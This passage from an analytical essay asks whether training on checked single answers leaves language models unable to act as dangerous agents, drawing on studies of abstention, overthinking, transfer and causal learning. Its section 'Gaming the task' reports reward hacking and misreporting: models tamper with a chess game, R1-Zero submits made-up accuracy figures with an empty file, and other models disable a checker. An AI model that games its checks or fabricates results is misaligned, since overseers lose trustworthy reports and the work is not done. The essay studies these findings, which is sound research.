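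Their closest test of reinforcement learning used Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first two stages, imitation of good responses and training on human preferences, mostly made the model better at withholding answers when it should, although it got worse at noticing missing context. The last stage was reinforcement learning with a checker, and the model's performance declined during it. That stage included both mathematics and instruction-following tasks that a program can verify, so mathematics alone can't explain the decline. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that clear-cut rewards push models towards definite answers, which fits the arithmetic above.

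The study's best-known figure, an average 24% drop in abstention, is less closely connected to single-answer training because it comes from two reasoning models, one based on Llama and the other on Qwen, that were trained to imitate written reasoning. These models abstained less than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. When the researchers let the Qwen-based model reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its ability to abstain stayed the same or got worse, depending on the test. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

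These models seem to detect that something is missing, since their reasoning often contained doubts before a confident final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on this by declining to answer. A system prompt that described when to hold back improved the models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. This suggests that the problem is more a habit of answering than an inability to detect the gap, and a habit is easier to change. Kirichenko and colleagues are less hopeful and regard the prompt as a practical aid that does not fix the underlying weakness. Their measurements are approximate, since the model that judged the responses agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

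### Thinking instead of looking

In a longer task, the model must also decide when to stop reasoning and check. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. Each model could read files, change code and run tests, and it saw the result after each step. The researchers use "overthinking" to mean planning at length without doing anything, issuing several dependent commands without waiting for the first result, or declaring the task finished without running a test. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 score almost 4,000 records of attempts for overthinking from 0 to 10, where 10 means the model had completely lost touch with its environment.

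Reasoning models had an average overthinking score of 3.5, compared with 2.2 for other models. The paper's text describes the difference as nearly threefold, but these averages differ by a factor of about 1.6. Models with higher scores fixed fewer faults. Each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models and about 16 percentage points lower among the others.

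The correlation is hard to interpret. A difficult fault might cause both long planning and failure. Giving up without a test also counts as overthinking and usually leaves the fault in place, so the score partly measures failure. The scoring model's input did not include whether each attempt had succeeded, which reduces the risk of bias, but it did include how each attempt ended.

Selecting attempts by their overthinking scores gives somewhat better evidence that the measure is useful. On its low reasoning setting, OpenAI's o1 fixed 21.0% of the faults. When Cuadron and colleagues ran it twice and kept the attempt with less overthinking, it fixed 27.3%, and with three runs it fixed 30.3%. The high setting fixed 29.1% and cost more than three runs on the low setting. These results don't show what causes the failed attempts, however.

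Comparisons between related models weaken the case against reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, averaged 2.28, against 2.31 for the ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The gap was clearer in smaller models trained to imitate R1, which scored 6.7 against 5.0 for their ordinary Qwen counterparts. If learning to reason from checked answers made models stop looking at their environment, R1 should have shown it. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that R1 avoided this because of its size and because it had little reinforcement learning on software engineering. That would make agentic practice the likelier cause, the reverse of what critics of single-answer training would expect.

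More reasoning didn't mean more overthinking either. The average overthinking score for o1 was 2.8 on its low reasoning setting and 2.4 on its high one. The way it issued commands made a much larger difference. With OpenAI's built-in format for calling tools, its success rate on the high setting rose from 29.1% to 47.7% and its overthinking score fell from 2.4 to 1.1. On a different test of tool use over several turns, the same format improved o1 only from 36% to 41%, so Cuadron and colleagues doubt that the format explains the whole gain. Still, the same model can look detached or attentive depending on the software around it. So DeepSeek's admission that R1 can't use search engines or calculators shows that R1 lacked the means and the practice, but doesn't establish that learning mathematics had damaged an ability it would otherwise have had.

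### What carries over from mathematics

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that changed only the training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 14-billion-weight Qwen base model on about 47,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They trained other copies to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems, then tested all the models on other subjects. The table leaves out a copy that imitated solutions without long reasoning.

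| Test | Base model | Imitation of long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
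| Detecting invented content (HaluEval) | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, while imitation lowered four of the seven. The researchers also found this pattern among more than 20 released reasoning models, though those differ in many other ways. One of the gains was in detecting invented content, which contrasts with the invented tools in Yin, Sha and colleagues' test. Training on mathematics may affect how a model handles missing tools, but it doesn't seem to make the model less reliable in general.

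ACPBench is the closest of these tests to acting, with questions about actions, the changes they bring about, and plans. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the model's score from 10.7% to 65.4%, but both imitation models scored higher, at 68.6% and 69.3%, so the gain isn't special to reinforcement learning. Three quite different kinds of training took the model to nearly the same score. Perhaps the base model often failed to put its answer in a usable form, in which case the rise overstates how much training improved its understanding of what actions do.

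This one test has a large influence on the study's summary figure. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) ÷ (average relative gain on mathematics)

The improvement from reinforcement learning carried over to programming and science, but much less than the model's index of 79.6 for other reasoning tasks suggests. ACPBench accounts for over four-fifths of the total gain on the four tests in that group, because the starting score was so low that the relative gain was more than 500%. Without ACPBench, the same formula gives an index of about 15.

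In the planning test, too, the model answers a question about an action without performing one or reading a result. Good scores show that a search policy learned on mathematics works on other problems that a model can solve by reasoning alone, including problems about actions. They don't show that the model can experiment with an unfamiliar system to learn how it behaves.

Huan and colleagues attribute the transfer to how little reinforcement learning changes the model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare each trained model's token probabilities with the base model's. On the instruction-following test, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitation of solutions without long reasoning. In one example, a job resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens and imitation had changed 158, many of them words like "wait"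 and "alternatively" that belong in a mathematics solution.

If so, single-answer training should leave most of a model's existing skill at acting unchanged. That fits R1's similarity to V3 on software faults, and Morris and colleagues' finding that tiny corrections were enough to store the effects of training. Yin, Sha and colleagues' results are less reassuring. After they trained a 7-billion-weight model on GSM8K, they measured its internal activity on a scale where 1 means no change. It stayed above 0.9 in every layer on mathematics problems, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on requests for tools. The two groups used different models and measures, so both may be right. Behaviour could change little on ordinary tests but more on requests that those tests leave out.

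Transfer looks less consistent when a model gets several tries. Liu, Wang and colleagues gave the 7-billion-weight Qwen model single-turn training on mathematics and measured its success within five tries on other tasks. Success rose from 13.3% to 26.3% on HotpotQA, whose factual questions require combining several passages, but fell from 62.5% to 50.8% on the science test GPQA. Huan and colleagues found a gain on GPQA, but they used a different model and measured ordinary accuracy. As with pass@k on mathematics, training may improve the first answer while reducing the variety of later ones. That would help an agent when mistakes have serious consequences but hurt it when it can learn only by trying different things.

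### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, requires players to learn by trying things. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to act to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of them. The best score by a leading model at release was 0.50%, even though such models were already excellent at competition mathematics, so skill at problems with checked answers was clearly not enough to do well at these games.

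By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with another harness, which had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. A score for acting can therefore depend heavily on the software around the model, as o1's gain from a different tool-call format also shows.

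The rise within six months shows that language models trained partly on checked answers can learn to explore. Its cause is much harder to establish, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much of Astra's training consisted of mathematics with a final answer and how much consisted of tool use, games or other tasks in which the model could read the results of its actions. Without that breakdown, the score is consistent with both the view that better reasoning was enough and the view that practice at acting was essential.

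## Does little experience of acting make dangerous agency unlikely?

If practice at acting turned out to be essential, a model without any might be safe for that very reason. The worry about dangerous agents is that an AI system could pursue an aim its developers never intended, carry out a plan over many steps, and do serious harm along the way. A sceptic about this danger can build an argument from what single-answer training leaves out:

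1. A dangerous agent needs to know what its actions cause.
2. That knowledge requires interventional experience.
3. Predicting text provides no such experience.
4. Single-answer training provides almost none.
5. So models trained in these two ways will not be dangerous agents.

Even if the first four statements are true, the conclusion follows only if "almost none" is too little and experience that a model gains after training doesn't count.

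### How much an agent needs to know

Long plans require knowledge of consequences. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must contain a model of its environment to reliably achieve goals that take many steps. An agent that couldn't predict how computers respond to its commands could hardly take over a network of them. The requirement is weaker for simple harms. An agent can succeed at one-step goals without such a model, and deleting a database takes one step.

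Ignorance can also cause harm. A model that expects the floor to stay dry whenever someone loosens a valve may flood a kitchen without intending harm. A lack of causal knowledge makes deliberate, well-executed harm less likely but accidents more likely. The sceptic can answer that such accidents are an ordinary engineering risk and that the argument is only about agents that pursue harmful aims effectively. Those agents do seem to need to know what their actions cause.

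### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

It is much less clear that this knowledge has to come from the agent's own experience. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, ask whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading about past experiments and then run new ones successfully. They divide the task into two stages: an expert intervenes on every variable in a system to find out what affects what, then uses the results to pursue a goal. The first stage is easy to imitate because the routine is the same every time. An imitator that carries it out on a new system will have the information it needs for the second stage.

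In the first experiment, each system had five variables, A to E, and the causal links and their strengths changed from one episode to the next. The agent had five moves for exploring. Each move set one variable to 4 or −4, and the agent saw all the values before and after. It was then told which variable to make as large as possible. If setting D to −4 had made E drop sharply, for example, setting D to 4 would be a good way to raise E. The agent, a small transformer, learned only by predicting the moves in recordings of an expert, and made no moves of its own until the test.

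The researchers excluded from the recordings any system in which D affected E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, changing D was the best way to raise E. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, which means it discovered and used an effect it had never seen in training. Its choices also matched the expert's better than they matched those of any of four simpler strategies, two of which relied only on correlations.

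The agent relied on acting during the test, and did much worse when the researchers removed its exploratory moves or only let it watch the system run. Variety in the recordings also mattered, as the strategy carried over well after training on 1,277 arrangements of the arrows but poorly after training on 195.

These results are consistent with the example of the prize and the frog, where the recordings left out what the expert knew. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the expert starts out ignorant and the recording contains everything it learns, so an imitator has the information behind the expert's later choices.

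In a second set of experiments, an agent was placed in a simulated room with objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking up the odd one out along one of these dimensions. It couldn't see which dimension counted, but it could test them. For example, it could use a magic wand to give one object a unique colour, then pick that object up to see whether colour was the right dimension. During training, some agents also had to predict written explanations of what each experiment had shown. These agents learned much more readily than agents trained on the moves alone.

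Explanations could even determine which feature agents used to choose objects when the recordings left this ambiguous. In one version, every rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so neither the moves nor the rewards showed which feature mattered. Agents later chose objects by shape if they had learned to predict explanations about shape, and by texture if the explanations had been about texture.

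Finally, the researchers turned the wand game into text and gave it to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games, in which the right dimension was always one of the same two. In the test game it was the third. Chinchilla could solve the test game only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. It did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it had found the answer.

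This refutes the claim that an agent must have acted before it can know how to find out what its actions cause, but it shows only what is possible. Chinchilla chose from a short list of options and had four good examples to follow, a set the researchers had picked by testing ten candidate sets. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary web text leads a model to experiment sensibly without such help. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that their systems were small, with few variables and no feedback loops, and that their agents had exactly the inputs and outputs each task needed. They expect models with active training to develop more robust strategies than passively trained ones.

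The agents in these experiments still needed interventional experience, but they got it during the test. The sceptic counts only a model's experience in training. Once someone connects the model to tools, it can act and read the results, and it may already know from text how to use those results.

### When observation and experiment disagree

A model may ignore experimental results it has been given. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, tested this in synthetic worlds where raising X raises Y, but a hidden cause makes Y tend to be low when X is high, just as headaches make a helpful pill look harmful in the aspirin diary. A model with about 26 million weights read a few records from such a world, then predicted Y for several values of X set from outside. Xun counted the direction as right if the predictions clearly rose with X.

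In Xun, training on more interventional data did not improve the models' predictions of the direction of effects. Xun raised the share of interventional samples in training from zero to 100% in six steps, while the records the model read before each question stayed observational. The models got the direction right in 50%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40% of worlds. The predicted effects grew larger as the share rose, but were still in the wrong direction.

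Xun then kept the share at 100% and trained separate models on different kinds of records.

| Records the model could read | Right direction | No clear direction | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Observational records can't settle the causal direction when there may be a hidden cause, so the difference between 7 and 41 worlds out of 50 is not very surprising. The middle row is more interesting because that model had the results of interventions and still got the direction wrong in 19 worlds. When Xun erased the observational records at test time, without retraining, the same model was right in seven of the nine worlds measured. In another test, it was right in 31 of 37 worlds when it read one observational record alongside the interventional ones, 22 when it read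 two, and 17 when it read four.

This gives the sceptic some support, since a larger share of interventional data in training did not by itself teach the models which way an effect runs. But the mixed model had learned how to use interventional records, and the observational ones kept it from doing so. An agent that runs its own tests adds interventional records to its context, but the context will usually also contain a lot of observational text, which Xun's results suggest could mislead it.

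These results are weak evidence about large models. The worlds were artificial, and the models had a vocabulary of 41 symbols. The effect also changed with model size. At 0.93 billion weights, the model trained only on interventional records found the right direction in only 14 of 50 worlds, and mostly predicted no clear effect. Xun could not tell whether the larger models had too little training. A commercial model is hundreds of times larger still, and its training data includes explanations of why correlations mislead, which Lampinen and colleagues found very useful.

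### What text provides

Predicting text gives a model no experience of its own actions, so the sceptic's statement about it is true as worded. But text contains the results of other people's actions. As Lampinen and colleagues put it, the data in a scientific paper don't become observational just because we read the paper instead of writing it. A log of someone fixing a program likewise records what they changed, what happened next and often why.

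How well a model uses this material is less certain. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) argues that transformers trained on text prediction don't learn to rely only on the causally relevant parts of what they have read, regardless of their size or how much data they get. But *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that language models can use examples in their context to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and that varied training data help. Both can be right, since a model may be able to reason about causes and still let irrelevant details sway it. Such a model would be an unreliable agent, but it could still predict some consequences of its actions.

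### Gaming the task

The sceptic's conclusion also implies that models with little experience of acting should be bad at finding ways to exploit a system, and researchers can test this.

In 2025, Palisade Research reported one of the first signs that models with little experience of acting may still be dangerous agents. In its chess experiment, reasoning models including OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 tampered with a game instead of just playing it (cited in Thaman, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 2026). This is called specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task without doing what its author wanted. R1-Zero is a better test of the sceptic's argument than R1, because its only training after text prediction was reinforcement learning, with no practice using tools.

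Thaman tested R1-Zero and 12 other models on tasks such as searching server logs or building a small prediction program. Each model could run commands, read files and see the results. The tasks had honest solutions but also shortcuts, such as copying the answer from one of the grading software's files.

| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% |
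| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% |

In one case, R1-Zero had to train a prediction program and report how accurate it was. It read the script that checked submissions and noticed that the script never opened the program. It made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as a sensible way to save time.

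R1-Zero's score of 81.2% is as awkward for the sceptic as the cheating. The model had learned from text and from marks on finished answers, yet it could work through tasks that required many actions. One reason, suggested by the made-up figures, may be that R1-Zero could read the checker's code and work out what the checker would accept without experimenting. Software is often like a mathematics problem in that the text contains what determines the result, so skill at reasoning can replace experience more than it could with a valve.

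The exact exploit rates may not be reliable. Thaman ran ten instances of each type of task, with six graded steps in each, so a single exploit in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%. V3's reported rates on the four types are between 0.4% and 0.8%, which is too low to fit those numbers. The gap between V3 and R1-Zero is probably too large for this discrepancy to explain.

### Where the cheating comes from

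V3 and R1-Zero share a base model, so what that model learned from text can't explain the gap in their exploit rates, though it probably explains how R1-Zero knew what a checking script was. Reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate for the cause of the gap, and OpenAI's reasoning models also had higher exploit rates than GPT-4o.

But V3 and R1-Zero also differ because V3 had learned from examples of how an assistant should respond, and R1-Zero had not. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to look for shortcuts, or V3's training may have taught it to avoid them. Testing the base model could help separate these explanations, but Thaman's list of models doesn't include it. Thaman calls the comparison observational for a similar reason. Claude Opus 4.5's cheating rate of zero shows at least that a capable model need not cheat on these tasks, although its rate rose to 1.2% on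 harder versions.

Most of these exploits also required an opening that the test's designers could have closed. A model can tamper with a chess game only if the set-up lets it do more than choose moves. When Thaman protected the grading files, restricted what the models could read and checked each step, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed. Thaman maintains that the unprotected version resembles common practice and was not an artificial trap.

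*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of training. The researchers put a Countdown puzzle's numbers and target in one file and the checker in another, and let the model edit both files. The model could earn its reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or making the checker accept anything. The researchers then trained eight existing models with GRPO.

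Two of the eight models learned to cheat from the marks alone, and the other six got better at the puzzle. One of the two, a 3-billion-weight Qwen model, ended up cheating in about 60% of cases by changing the target to a number it could reach. The researchers then trained models to imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating, before giving them the same reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model that had not cheated before now did so in 96% of cases. It almost always disabled the checker, as if the examples had taught it a particular method.

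A few examples in text can give a model a habit that reinforcement learning then strengthens. This complicates the sceptic's claim that single-answer training adds almost nothing. Such training may add little knowledge of how the world responds and still determine what a model does with the knowledge it has. The sceptic's claim is more plausible for ordinary mathematics. Khalifa and colleagues note that when a checker only compares an answer with a key, there is practically no loophole, so a model gets little practice at cheating.

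None of this amounts to a dangerous agent. Making up accuracy figures in a sealed test falls far short of carrying out a harmful plan over weeks, and the models may not have seen it as breaking any rule. But R1-Zero found out how a system worked, noticed a weakness and used it. If the sceptic's argument were right, it should mostly lack those abilities.

### Single-answer problems in current training

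The argument also applies less to newer models, because few developers now stop at single-answer training. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a shift from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which R1 made famous, to training in which models act over many turns.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes one stage of reinforcement learning that combines reasoning problems, agent tasks and training on human preferences. Of the six specialised areas, one is mathematics and three are kinds of agent work. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, lists almost four times as many agent tasks.

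| Type of agent task | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing and writing software | 24,667 | 120,000 |
| Searching for information | 50,275 | 150,000 |
| Running code to solve problems | 5,908 | (not listed) |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 50,000 |

For comparison, DeepSeek trained R1 on 26,000 mathematics questions. The numbers of tasks don't show how much training each kind received, so we can't use them to work out what share of training still consists of single-answer problems. The shift toward agent tasks is clear enough, though. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm after the text-prediction stage and says all the substantive changes were in the data, including automated ways of producing tasks and environments for agents.

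DeepSeek trained an experimental version of V3.2, called Speciale, only on reasoning data. The sceptic's argument applies much better to a model like Speciale than to V3.2 itself, whose training included tens of thousands of tasks that required it to act and read the results.

### Are the new tasks real enough?

The sceptic's best reply is that most of this practice is narrow and some of it is simulated, so it may teach a model little about acting in general. The reports contain good evidence for this. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) says that suitable tasks for search and tool use are scarce, so the model's developers generated them. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that turn existing fixed tasks, including mathematical data, into interactive ones by wrapping them in programmed rules. An agent takes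 more actions in such a task, but it may learn nothing it couldn't have worked out from the original problem.

DeepSeek's example of general tool use is planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou. The model must avoid repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and the limit on its other spending depends on the price of the second night's hotel. It has about 14 tools that look up facts in a database and one that submits the finished plan. None of them books a room or changes a price. The model practises finding and combining information, but nothing in the simulated cities responds to what it does. A language model also wrote the tools and tasks, so if it shares a false belief with the model being trained, the training might not correct it.

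Xun's small models illustrate how narrow practice can bias a model. In all their training worlds, raising X raised Y. Xun then took the model trained only on interventional records and tested it on 27 worlds from another source, where raising X lowered Y. It got the direction wrong in 24 of them. Training on effects in both directions corrected this in familiar worlds, but in the unfamiliar ones the model still leaned towards predicting a positive effect.

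The objection that the tasks are simulated applies to only a small share of them. Made-up environments account for about 5% of the tasks on DeepSeek's list and 16% of those on Xiaomi's. The rest use real software, such as search engines and code repositories, although a language model, not a user, often writes the requests. A model that edits a program and runs its tests is intervening on a real system, and the output can differ from what the model predicted.

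The effect of narrow experience is harder to judge. Xiaomi's developers report that training on software tasks also improved their model on other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. That counts against the sceptic, but it comes from the developers' own tests, which may resemble the training more than a hospital or a power station does. The usual training method also doesn't teach a model to predict what its commands will do, as the experiments with terminals showed.

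Sceptics have had to change their argument, however. They originally relied on models' lack of experience, which anyone could confirm by looking at how single-answer training works. They now argue that the experience models get won't carry over to situations where they could do harm. This has to be tested separately for each kind of situation, and the answer may change with each new set of training tasks. People who expect danger have to show that the experience does carry over, and success at fixing software doesn't prove that a model could manage a long plan among people who would notice and resist it.

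The sceptic's position is weakest where models' practice at acting is most realistic. A language model can do most things only through a computer, and developers are already training models to edit files, run commands and react to the results on computers. These models' knowledge of physical equipment, such as valves, may still come entirely from text.
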